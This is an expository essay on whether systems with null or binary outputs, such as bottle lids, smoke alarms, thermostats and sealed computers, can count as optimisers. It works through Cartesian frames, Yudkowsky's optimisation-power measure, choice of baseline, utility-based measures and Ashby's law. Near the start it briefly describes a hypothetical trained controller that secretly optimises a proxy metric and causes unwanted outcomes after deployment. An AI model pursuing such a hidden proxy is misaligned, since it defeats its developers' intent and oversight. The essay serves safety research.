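# Can a system with a null or binary output be an optimiser?

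## The question, and what counts as a null or binary output

In AI safety research, an optimiser is the part of the world credited with steering outcomes towards a target. An outcome is how something turns out, such as the temperature of a room at midnight or the result of a chess game. The target is the set of outcomes the system steers towards or, where some outcomes are merely better than others, their ranking from worse to better. In *Optimization*, the research group Dovetail describes optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region of the space of possible states.

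A chess program fits this description because its output is its moves, which steer the game into the small share of positions in which it has won. A bottle lid, by contrast, has no output, a smoke alarm may stay silent for years, and a thermostat's switch is either on or off. If optimising means steering, it is hard to see what such systems could steer with, but the lid still keeps water in the bottle and the thermostat still keeps the room warm. There is no accepted formal definition to settle the question, and according to Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, people tend to feel that they know an optimising system when they see one.

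The question matters in practice. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, worries that people will write code that contains an optimiser without realising it. In his example, a programmer uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to find a controller, a neural network that takes in a percept and returns an action. Training selects a controller that earns a high reward. Unknown to the programmer, this controller is itself an optimiser, which picks actions that score well on some metric that has so far correlated closely with the reward. After deployment, the metric and the reward may stop correlating, and the controller may then cause outcomes nobody wanted. Filan would like a definition that someone could check against the source code before running the code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises a similar theoretical worry that a search through any space rich enough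 to contain agents may find one by accident.

If a small output ruled out optimisation, part of Filan's problem would be solved. A reviewer could conclude that a program is not an optimiser because it only prints yes or no, or prints nothing. Whether that inference holds depends a lot on what counts as printing nothing.

### Fixed outputs, chosen nulls and missing channels

The phrase "null output" covers three different situations. One is a *fixed output*, where the system does the same thing whatever happens around it, as a screw-on lid stays put. A fixed output can also involve activity. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a wiki page with test cases for words like "optimiser", includes an agent that always twitches and so, like the lid, has only one option. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) discusses a broken thermostat that always sets the room to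 20°.

A smoke alarm in a smokeless kitchen gives a *chosen null*. It is silent, but it would sound if smoke reached it. "Chosen" here means only that another output was available, not that the alarm deliberated. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* contains another example, though it was built for a different purpose. Filan imagines himself playing Go fairly well while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him without his knowing. If Filan starts to play really bad moves, or dies, Shin will take over and do an even better job of winning. Shin does nothing as long as Filan plays well, but it would still be odd to put Shin in the same category as the chair.

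A computer sealed in a steel box, with no screen, printer or network cable, has *no output channel*. It may be running any program, but its builders intended no signal from that program to reach the outside.

A system has a *binary output* if it has two possible outputs, like a thermostat that switches heating on or off. "Binary" describes all the outputs a system could produce, while "null" describes its output on a particular occasion, so both terms can apply to the same device. A smoke alarm, for example, has a binary output, which is null when the alarm is silent.

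### Why the single output is not enough

In a kitchen without smoke, the lid and the smoke alarm both do nothing, so their behaviour looks the same however long we watch. They differ in their *output sets*, meaning all the outputs each could give.

Information theory starts from the same idea. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wrote that what matters to the engineer is that a message is selected from a set of possible messages. The system has to work for every message in the set, because nobody knows when designing it which one the sender will pick. Shannon therefore measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages, assuming they are all equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the *bit*, which corresponds to one halving of the possibilities. A relay, or any other device with two stable positions, can store one bit. A teletype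 with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol, since 2⁵ = 32. An output set with one member carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits, for both the twitching agent and the lid. A binary output carries at most one bit per occasion, and less if one output is more likely than the other.

Silence can therefore carry information. A family with a working alarm relies on the alarm's silence when they go to sleep, but they would learn nothing from that silence if they knew the battery was dead.

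Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames extends the point from information to control. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, represents a situation as a grid in which each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. His own example concerns someone who may or may not carry an umbrella, in rain or in sun. The same grid works for a smoke alarm:

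| The alarm | Smoke | No smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Dead battery | silent | silent |
| Stuck on | sounds | sounds |
| Working | sounds | silent |
| Reversed wiring | silent | sounds |

Each row is a policy, a rule for what to do in each circumstance. Two outputs and two sensor readings make 2² = 4 policies. The dead alarm and the working alarm differ only when there is smoke, so someone who visits only on smokeless days sees just the right-hand column, where the two match.

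*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant 2020), a set of slides for a talk, gives exact definitions of ensuring, preventing and controlling. Let S be a set of possible worlds, such as those in which there is an umbrella. An agent can *ensure* S if at least one row, meaning one of its options, lies wholly inside S, and can *prevent* S if at least one row lies wholly outside it. The agent *controls* S if it can do both. An umbrella carrier who cannot see the weather controls whether there is an umbrella. One who can see the weather also controls whether the umbrella's presence matches the rain. If the grid has only one row, that row would have to lie both wholly inside and wholly outside S for the agent to control S. This is impossible if the grid has at least one column, so an agent with a single option controls nothing. Garrabrant describes such an agent as a powerless bystander. I know of no clearer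 statement of why a fixed output seems to disqualify a system as an optimiser.

An agent can have several policies and still control nothing. In another of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor may strike before the umbrella carrier is born. In the meteor column of the grid, all four of the carrier's policies lead to the same world, and that one column is enough to leave the carrier with no control. Control in this sense also doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Garrabrant's grid lists what an agent could bring about, and we need a separate argument that the agent favours any of it.

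It can be unclear what a system "could" have done. A working smoke alarm, for example, could not have sounded on a day without smoke. Demski and Garrabrant describe a sharper form of this problem for programs that can predict their own behaviour. If such a program is certain not to take an action A, then P(A) = 0, and the probability of a result B given A, which is P(B and A)/P(A), becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes the related point that a controller such as a heat-seeking missile only ever takes one path, so its target is small only compared with paths it did not take. For simple devices, we can solve the problem by varying the circumstances, such as by holding a match under the alarm. We still have to decide which circumstances to include, since few people would count melting in a furnace as a plastic lid's second output.

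Whether a null output is chosen or fixed can also depend on when the system is considered. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) models the agent after a commitment as a subagent of the agent before it, and the subagent has fewer options. If a night watchman tapes his own mouth shut, his silence is a chosen null until the tape goes on and close to a fixed output afterwards.

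### Where the system stops

A system's possible outputs depend on where its boundary is drawn. If the system is only a thermostat's switch, the output is a contact that is open or closed. If it also includes the boiler, the output is heat, in any amount from none to the boiler's maximum. Moving the boundary changes the output set from two members to a continuum without any physical change to the equipment. Garrabrant raises the same difficulty about people when he asks whether someone's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. Abel and colleagues discuss the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. They conclude that any verdict on whether a system is an agent depends on a frame the observer supplies, and that the boundary is one part of that frame.

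Dovetail's *Optimizer* contains a rough test that makes the choice of which region to credit with optimisation less arbitrary. Take two states of the world that differ only in one region. If optimisation follows from one state and not from the other, that is good evidence for crediting the region. The result depends on the surroundings, so a thermostat that passes the test when connected to a heater would fail it in a drawer. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* avoids the choice by defining an optimising system to include both the optimiser and what it optimises.

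Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain why the boundary is so troublesome. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels. If he puts the controller down, the game receives no button presses, and nothing else about him can affect it. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to optimise and is made of the same stuff. She has no well-defined input and output channels. If she decides to do nothing, she still breathes, occupies a chair and perhaps worries the people who expected her to speak.

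Every physical machine is in Emmy's position. A computer that draws 300 watts gives off practically all of it as heat, whether or not it is boxed. It also takes up floor space and adds to the electricity bill, and if its power draw rises and falls with the computation, someone with a meter on the cable can learn a little about that computation. So "no output channel" describes what the builders intended, and a machine with a null output still affects its surroundings.

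In Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild's framework, two acts that lead to the same result in every environment count as the same act. The framework also allows coarser and finer descriptions of the world; a coarse one might record that Amy had a sandwich for lunch but not the colour of her socks. Suppose the sealed computer could run any of a thousand programs. In a description that leaves out heat and electricity, running any of them counts as the same act, so the box is as inert as the lid. If the description includes the electricity meter, running programs that use different amounts of electricity counts as different acts.

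### A first answer: sensing, options and a link

One reader who commented on Filan's essay about bottle caps proposed a test that bears on null and binary outputs. Under this test, an optimiser must have some awareness of another system's state, at least two ways of behaving that affect that system, and a connection from awareness to action that tends to increase some objective. Demski similarly writes that bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or actuators, whereas a thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a policy of correcting whatever is wrong.

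The reader's test overlaps with the four conditions for agency that Abel and colleagues take largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The last condition roughly combines the reader's requirements for sensing and the link. The reader's test doesn't require a boundary, and this omission causes some problems below.

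The objective is the weakest of the reader's requirements. Abel and colleagues point out that someone could credit the broken thermostat with the goal of setting the room to 20°, or a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. If objectives are that easy to assign, the test has to rely on sensing and options, and neither is much use alone. Garrabrant counts an agent as able to observe something if the agent can make its choices depend on that thing. An agent with only one option vacuously meets this condition for everything, because every "if this, then that" policy leads to the same act.

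The lid fails the test because it senses nothing and has only one option, even though it keeps the water in very reliably. This is why Filan uses a bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions based only on results.

The silent smoke alarm does better, because it has a sensor, two options and a connection between them, and its silence on a given day does not count against it. But the reader asked for options that affect the system the device senses, and the horn does nothing to smoke. The alarm therefore fails if the system is the air in the kitchen. It passes if the system is the whole household, including people who wake up and leave, and its objective is then to have fewer people in burning buildings. The household seems the more sensible choice, though not the only possible one. An alarm with a dead battery fails under either choice.

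Whether the sealed computer passes the test depends on which system it is supposed to be optimising. Suppose it is playing chess against a second program in the same box. It passes with respect to the game, because it reads the position from memory, has legal moves to choose from and picks moves that tend to win. It usually fails with respect to the outside world, because its heat and power draw have no connection to any objective. But a program that could see a thermometer through a camera, and worked the processor harder whenever the room got cold, would pass through its waste heat alone.

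The thermostat's switch passes the reader's test if the system's boundary includes the sensor, since a switch alone senses nothing. There is a serious argument that calling a thermostat an optimiser is too generous. It has two outputs but only one policy, which the manufacturer built in, so it is a single row in Garrabrant's grid. Abel and colleagues point out more generally that a fixed rule mapping inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The reader's test depends on the number of outputs, regardless of who picked the policy. The reader was also relaxed about where options come from, and would call the bubbles in a liquid optimisers for finding low pressure if one grants that they have the "option" of moving another way.

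The test also doesn't specify a baseline for "tends to increase". For the thermostat, the baseline might be the same room with no thermostat, or with a switch that flips at random. The size of the increase depends on this choice, and so does any figure for optimisation power, Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure in bits of how improbable an equally good outcome would otherwise have been.

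## Measuring how far the future has been narrowed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays started much of this discussion, set out his measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, from those the system favours least to those it favours most, and a way of counting them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Rank every possible outcome.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, including that one.
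3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take minus the logarithm of the result, to base 2.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the measure of optimisation is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky writes that an optimiser with 20 bits of power can hit a one-in-a-million target.

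Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the fractions get extremely small. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add the bits for independent results. A one-in-eight result (3 bits) and an independent one-in-four result (2 bits) together make a one-in-32 result (5 bits).

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, ranked from 1st (best) to 1,024th (worst). Reaching the 1st scores 10 bits, since 1,024 = 2¹⁰. The 2nd scores 9 bits, the 512th scores 1 bit, and the 700th scores −log₂(700/1,024), or about 0.55 bits. The worst outcome scores 0, because every outcome is at least that good.

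If some outcomes are more likely than others, we add up their probabilities instead of counting them. The score is minus the logarithm of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one. Most of the difficulty with the measure comes from deciding what those probabilities are.

### Better outcomes and fewer outcomes

A device can narrow the future without improving it. Suppose 1,024 outcomes are equally likely without the device, and the device always brings about the lowest-ranked one. The entropy, which for equally likely outcomes is the logarithm of their number, falls from 10 bits to 0, but the device's optimisation power is 0.

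A system can also widen the range of outcomes while improving them. An unheated room might be at 5° every winter night, while a cheap heater leaves it anywhere between 18° and 22°. The heater has widened the range of temperatures, but the people in the room prefer any temperature in that range to 5°.

For Yudkowsky, the set of outcomes at least as good as the actual one has to be small. He describes the score as negentropy (negative entropy) relative to a preference ordering. In his example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch to the right position removes one bit of uncertainty. The second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to turn up somewhere else, for instance as a photon of waste heat. But nobody cares about the photon, so entropy has gone down relative to people's preferences.

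*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* uses narrowing in the plainer sense of entropy, with many initial configurations funnelling into a few target states. Since total entropy cannot fall, the paper concludes that optimisation can only reduce the entropy of a subsystem. Flint's small target set, reached from many starting points, is also about spread, as is Dovetail's phrase about steering into a smaller region. However, Dovetail's more formal *Order-theoretic optimization* looks only at whether the state moves up an ordering over time. An ordering can show improvement, but showing that one system optimises more strongly than another usually also takes a probability measure or a utility function.

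Whether a system that aims at disorder counts as an optimiser depends on whether optimising means narrowing the spread of outcomes or moving up a ranking of them. One reader of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) contrasted asteroid strikes, which could greatly increase entropy on Earth, with powerful optimisers, which could greatly decrease it. Another replied that an optimiser could be trying to maximise entropy on Earth. The second reader is right if optimising means moving up a ranking, since disorder can be ranked highest. The ranking sense is also more useful for null and binary outputs, because a jammed switch can reduce the spread of outcomes just as well as a working one.

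However, people can make up a ranking after the fact. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking string, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's answer is to compare message lengths. Describing a system by its preferences is worthwhile only if this shortens the description of events by more bits than it takes to state the preferences. In the example, stating which of the 1,024 outcomes a device favours takes 10 bits. This shortens the description of a single hit on that outcome by only 10 bits, so the total is no shorter.

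If the device hits the same outcome every time after that, stating its preference does become worthwhile, but a simpler description may work just as well. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always comes up heads. Saying that the coin wants heads adds nothing to the prediction that it will always come up heads. He thinks talk of optimisation is useful when observers can predict the final outcome but not the steps towards it. This counts against calling a system with a fixed output an optimiser, even if it scores many bits.

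### The same device under different baselines

Suppose our device can either act, which leads to the best of the 1,024 outcomes, or do nothing, which leads to the 700th best. It acts. Measured against all 1,024 outcomes, this scores 10 bits. Measured against a coin flip between the device's two outputs, it scores only 1 bit, because a coin flip would have done as well half the time. The other nine bits come from the fact that one of the outputs leads to the best outcome, which was true before the device did anything.

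A device with a fixed output that leads to the best outcome also scores 10 bits against all the outcomes. It scores 0 bits against its own outputs, since a random pick from one option always gives the same result.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar question of credit for the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimisation once, when they built it, while the machine has to optimise each game separately.

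A further possible baseline is a default action, and the obvious default is doing nothing. The table gives the scores for four cases.

| What happens | Against all 1,024 outcomes | Against a random pick from its own outputs | Against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device acts and reaches the best outcome; doing nothing leads to the 700th | 10 bits | 1 bit | infinite |
| The device does nothing and reaches the 700th outcome; acting leads to the best | 0.55 bits | 0 | 0 |
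| The device does nothing and reaches the best outcome; acting leads to the 700th | 10 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| The device can only do nothing, and reaches the best outcome | 10 bits | 0 | 0 |

The score is infinite because doing nothing would certainly have led to the 700th outcome. The baseline probability of doing as well as the device did is therefore 0, and minus the logarithm of 0 is infinite. The score is finite only if there is some doubt about what would have happened without the device. For example, if the owner of a room-tidying robot thinks the room had a 1-in-2,048 chance of being tidy without it, a tidy room scores 11 bits. An owner who was more confident that the room would have stayed untidy would give the robot a higher score for the same work.

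The last column is unfair to null outputs because it uses doing nothing as the baseline, so they always score 0. In the third row, the device makes the right choice, and acting would have been 699 places worse, but it still scores 0. Shin Jinseo would also score 0 for standing behind Filan and letting him win at Go. If the baseline were instead a Shin who sometimes took over and played random moves, the real Shin would score above 0 for his restraint. Using doing nothing as the baseline therefore assumes that a null output cannot be optimisation.

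We could also compare the outcome with what would happen if the system were removed. This seems natural for a bottle lid. If an open bottle keeps its water on one trip in eight, a lid that keeps the water in scores 3 bits. Removing a smoke alarm with a dead battery changes nothing, which also seems right. But this method counts everything a machine's body does, so a broken computer that happens to prop a door open would score well for keeping it open.

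Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimisation, ran into this difficulty in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). He could not work out how to specify the possible states of the world "in the absence of" an optimisation process. He asked whether the matter that composes the process is gone or is there but "not acting", what counts as a null action, and whether the process never existed. He thought these questions were easier to answer for an AI in a black box than for evolution or a forest fire.

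One reader suggested replacing the system's output with random noise. For an AI whose only link to the world is a one-gigabit network connection, each of the 2^(10⁹) signals it could send in a second would be equally likely. This method separates optimisation power from physical power. No pattern of nerve signals would raise a paralysed person's arm, so the paralysis would not lower their brain's score. Another reader pointed out that the method doesn't work if brain damage caused the paralysis.

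The suggestion met several objections. Forest fires, natural selection and car factories have no clear list of outputs to pick from at random. Treating the outputs as equally likely also needs to be justified. And random outputs can be very destructive, so they make an odd status quo. A car with random inputs jerks around and hits things, whereas a car with no capability sits still. The proposer replied that the crashing car was the correct example of zero intelligence.

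The random baseline is more attractive for binary devices than for forest fires, because two outputs are easy to list. The score still depends a lot on listing the right outputs. For example, a relay that has jammed at "off", where "on" would set off an explosion, scores 1 bit if we count "on" as one of its outputs and 0 bits if we don't.

*Selection vs Control* explains why some systems are easier to score than others. A selection process, such as a program that searches an explicit list of candidates, has a stated set of possibilities and objective, so we can compare its choice with a random item from the list. With a controller, the un-optimised baseline is much less clear, and we may have to infer the objective too.

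Constructing a baseline also requires us to forget something we know. In the discussion of *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader quoted a passage on this from *Meaning and Agency*. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, and he can predict that they will arrive but not which turns they will take. The baseline is a driver who turns at random. Yudkowsky doesn't expect to miss his flight, so to use this baseline he has to forget that a capable friend is driving while remembering everything else about the trip. To do that, he must already know which part of the world is the friend. *Meaning and Agency* concludes that the measure is better suited to checking agents after the fact than to finding them.

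A critic of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that, on this approach, knowing more about a system makes it less of an optimiser, and someone who knew everything would see no optimisers at all. Altair replied that the baseline is what someone would expect if they believed there were no optimiser, whatever they actually believe. He also distinguished measuring optimisation from defining it, and he defines it as a state moving up an ordering. Similarly, objects have length, but "a thing that has length" is not the definition of an object. I think this reply answers the objection, but it doesn't settle which baseline to use, and another critic called finding the default distribution "the entire problem".

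### How well luck scores

Only the worst outcome scores 0 on Yudkowsky's measure, so luck alone earns a positive score on average. Suppose the outcomes form a continuous ranking and nothing is steering. Let u be the share of outcomes at least as good as the one that happens. Without steering, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average score is

∫₀¹ −log₂(u) du = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

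Half of all random outcomes score at least 1 bit, a quarter score at least 2, and one in 1,024 scores at least 10. The average is about 1.44 bits for a continuous ranking and almost the same, 1.437 bits, for 1,024 separate outcomes. If doing nothing is the default and leaves the outcome to chance, a null output also averages about 1.44 bits.

A single success by a binary device therefore does not prove that it is optimising, because the device could reach only two outcomes and a coin flip would have reached the better one half the time. The success scores 10 bits when measured against all the outcomes, but this does not mean that chance had only a 1-in-1,024 probability of producing it. Measured against the device's own two outputs, it scores 1 bit, not much more than the 0.5 bits that coin flipping averages. A coin would have a 1-in-1,024 chance of matching the device only if the device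 succeeded ten times in a row, since (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the score to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one by chance alone. To update our beliefs, we should instead compare how probable the actual result is with an optimiser and without one. If we knew in advance that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimiser, even though a result at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

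Suppose a working binary device picks the better output 99% of the time. One success favours a working device over a coin flipper by 0.99/0.5, or about 2 to 1, and ten successes in a row favour it by about 926 to 1. But if the same output was better in all ten trials, a device stuck on that output would also have succeeded every time, and the evidence favours the stuck device over the working one by about 1.1 to 1. Ruling out a stuck device requires trials in which the other output would be better.

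Scores from repeated trials can be added or averaged. Suppose a machine always solves a puzzle that has eight equally likely states and one solution. Its total score is 3 bits after one attempt and 6 bits after two, but it hasn't become any better at the puzzle. Its average stays at 3 bits, though an average over a short run can still be misleading. Suppose a second machine reaches the second-best state twice and then the best one, which scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, or 2⅓ per attempt. If it would nearly always find the best state in a longer run, its true average is close to 3.

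### Later measures

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it gives the same result whether the second-best outcome is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. Later proposals tried to account for this difference using a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A gamble's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant or adding the same amount to each leaves the preferred gambles unchanged, so the numbers have no natural unit or zero point. A measure of optimisation shouldn't depend on which unit and zero point are chosen.

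Altair's 2012 proposal divides the rate at which expected utility rises by the absolute value of expected utility. Doubling every utility doesn't affect the result, but adding 100 to each does. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, at the point where a system has no resources and cannot do anything.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* measures every utility from the worst outcome. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This doesn't depend on the unit or the zero point, but the paper objects that a terrible outcome that cannot happen still affects the score, and says that adding one can make the score arbitrarily low. As far as I can tell, the score rises instead. Suppose two outcomes, worth 0 and 1, are equally likely. Reaching the better one scores 0 bits, because it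 accounts for all the expected utility. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises the score to almost exactly 1 bit, which is Yudkowsky's figure. An impossible outcome shouldn't change the score in either direction, so the paper's search for another measure was justified.

One reader suggested measuring utility from the outcome of the null action instead of the worst outcome. But the formula would then divide by the null action's expected advantage over itself, which is zero.

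The same essay examines a proposal by John Wentworth that connects utility with compression. Wentworth converts a utility function u into a probability distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power u. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code built for that distribution. This links narrowing the future to preferring some outcomes over others, but it doesn't produce a fixed scale, because doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits gained without changing the preferences.

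*Optimisation Measures* then asks whether any measure could do everything its authors wanted. They take as given a default distribution, the distribution that results from the system's action, and a utility function. The score should meet these conditions:

- It changes smoothly when the inputs do.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't affect it.
- Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't affect it.
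- It is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- It is higher whenever expected utility is higher.
- The score of a random mixture of two actions is the same mixture of their scores.
- It is interesting and not weird.

The paper proves that a score meets the first six conditions only if it is the expected value of the original utility function with a new zero point and unit. One example is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. For our two-output device, with the best and 700th outcomes as the fixed pair, always choosing the best scores 0.5 if the default is a coin flip. A fixed output scores 0 if the default is that same output. These scores are sensible, but they only restate expected utility, so they fail the last condition, that the score be "interesting". Because "interesting" has no formal definition,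 the paper calls this only "moderately strong evidence" that nothing can meet all seven conditions, and leaves open that a subtler choice of unit might work.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the conditions. It is not smooth, it can be nonzero when expected utility is unchanged, and it can give a lower score to a system with higher expected utility. The paper illustrates the last failure with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. A system that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A system that gets the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

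Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition on mixtures and defining the optimisation achieved as the least disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good. Disturbance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A large disturbance therefore scores low if a much smaller one would have done just as well. When expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance needed to get back to something as good as the default. This definition provably meets the other five formal conditions. If the null output is itself the default, it scores exactly 0, even if the result happens to be good.

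On Garrabrant's measure, a binary device can score more than 1 bit against a coin flip, because the score depends on the device's reliability as well as the number of options it has. If the device picks the better output with probability q, where q is at least 1/2, its score is −½ log₂(4q(1 − q)). It scores 0 bits when it is right half the time, 0.74 bits at 90% and 2.33 bits at 99%, and the score grows without limit as q approaches 1.

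It isn't obvious that a measure of optimisation should follow expected utility. One reader imagined someone who wants to maximise income and can either get a menial job or rob somebody at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the reader asked, why should the robbery count as less optimisation? The reply was that we may want to credit only *useful* optimisation, no matter how hard the robbery was.

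Altair later returned to plain orderings in an introduction to optimisation that he left as a draft. He calls Yudkowsky's score the *absolute* optimisation of a state, and defines *relative* optimisation as the difference between the scores of two states. Moving from the 700th outcome to the 1st scores 10 − 0.55 = 9.45 bits, and staying in the same state scores 0. A system therefore no longer gets credit for starting in a good state. But the measure doesn't identify what caused a change. If a device does nothing while the outcome improves from the 700th to the 1st by itself, the relative optimisation is still 9.45 bits. Altair accepts that optimisation in his sense includes balls rolling into basins, and reserves the word "agent" for something narrower.

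### Same score, different effort

Yudkowsky's measure also ignores how a system reached its outcome. *How to measure optimisation power* criticises it for measuring how hard a solution is to find by chance rather than how good the solution is. An AI could find a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A reader defended the measure, arguing that such a small gain can be due to the problem rather than a fault in the AI. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1, one bit is enough to get a nearly perfect solution, and another hundred bits will hardly help.

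Another reader's objection is harder to answer. A program that does subtraction can get the same score as one that solves the satisfiability problem, which is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. This happens if we choose the instances so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at both tasks, even though nobody knows an efficient method for solving satisfiability in general. By this measure, a pocket calculator would be as powerful as a machine that could solve some of the hardest problems in computer science.

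The gap can also come entirely from the surroundings. A critic of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first shows vastly more optimisation power when measured against all possible worlds. The difference shrinks to 1 bit when the comparison is with a random press. The critic also noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score can depend mostly on where the agent is. Robin Hanson similarly objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals.

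The version of this complaint that matters most for null outputs compares an agent that always outputs zeros with one that has to search for its output. Suppose an environment has 2ᴺ possible trajectories, one for each string of N bits. The first agent outputs N zeros. The second outputs a string that a hash function (a scrambling function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse) turns into all zeros. Finding that string takes a huge amount of computation. Both agents narrow the world down to one trajectory in 2ᴺ. If N = 10, that is one in 1,024, and both agents score 10 bits if each ranks its own trajectory highest. Intuitively, though, the second agent is doing more optimisation.

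Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in his earlier essay, where he suggested measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. But this measure makes the problem worse here, because the agent that prints zeros uses almost no resources and so is rated the more intelligent of the two.

Changing the baseline helps only if the agents have different output sets. Suppose the first agent can print only zeros, while the second could have printed any of the 1,024 strings. The first then scores 0 bits against its own possible outputs, and the second scores 10 bits against its own. But if the second agent runs the same compute-intensive calculation every time and always prints the same string, both score 0.

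## How much of the narrowing a binary output can explain

A score of 10 bits measures how rare an outcome was, but not how much of that rarity came from the device's output and how much from the surroundings. A device with two outputs can make only a limited difference each time it acts, and results from cybernetics and information theory quantify this limit.

### Two responses to eight disturbances

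W. Ross Ashby published the earliest of these results in 1956 and called it the law of requisite variety. "Variety" here means the number of distinct states something can take.

Ashby described a game. A disturbance picks a row of a table, and a regulator, knowing the row, picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator's aim is to keep the number of different outcomes small, whichever rows come up. This table has eight disturbances and two responses:

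| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Regulator's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | A, giving a |
| 2 | b | a | B, giving a |
| 3 | c | d | A, giving c |
| 4 | d | c | B, giving c |
| 5 | e | f | A, giving e |
| 6 | f | e | B, giving e |
| 7 | g | h | A, giving g |
| 8 | h | g | B, giving g |

A regulator that always gives response A allows all eight outcomes. One that follows the last column reduces them to four, and no other choice of responses gives fewer. Each outcome appears only once in each of the two response columns, so it can occur in at most two rows, and eight rows need at least four outcomes. The disturbances have a variety of 3 bits and the responses 1 bit, so at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits remain in the outcomes.

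The regulator's choice between A and B also has to depend on which disturbance has occurred. If the choice were random, all eight outcomes would still occur eventually.

The law requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column of the table, meaning that different disturbances must have different outcomes if the response stays the same. Otherwise, column A could contain the same outcome eight times, and a regulator that always responded with A would allow only one outcome. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for such cases by subtracting a term, K, for the variety that passive buffering removes. The variety of the outcomes is then at least V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances and V(R) that of the responses. For a binary output, V(R) is at most 1 bit, so any reduction beyond that must come from buffering.

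Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that Ashby's principle is a limited tautology, not a general law, and that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers. The law does follow from counting cells, but that makes it more useful here, because no change to the regulator's internal design can get around it when its condition holds. Designers who forget the condition might, for example, add responses to a heating system when the house needs thicker walls.

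### Acting with and without an observation

Ashby's law counts outcomes. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later proved a related limit for entropy, which also covers outcomes that are not equally likely. They distinguish open-loop control, where the controller acts without information about the state of the system, from closed-loop control, where it has some. In Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), the limit is

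ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is the entropy that the controller removes when it acts on an observation. ΔH_open is the most entropy that any controller with the same actions could remove without an observation. I(X;C) is the *mutual information* between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. If C is the controller's output, I(X;C) is at most 1 bit for a binary output and exactly 0 for a fixed one.

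Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, and a reset button returns it to the start state from any of them. Pressing the button removes 10 bits of entropy. A device that presses it every time has a fixed output and needs no information about the machine, so all 10 bits belong to ΔH_open and come from how the designer wired the button.

Suppose a device can either leave a coin as it lies or turn it over. Each action preserves or swaps the two faces, so if the device acts without looking, a fair coin remains equally likely to show heads or tails, and ΔH_open is 0. If the device looks first and turns the coin over only when it shows tails, the coin always ends up heads. This removes 1 bit of entropy, all of it due to the observation.

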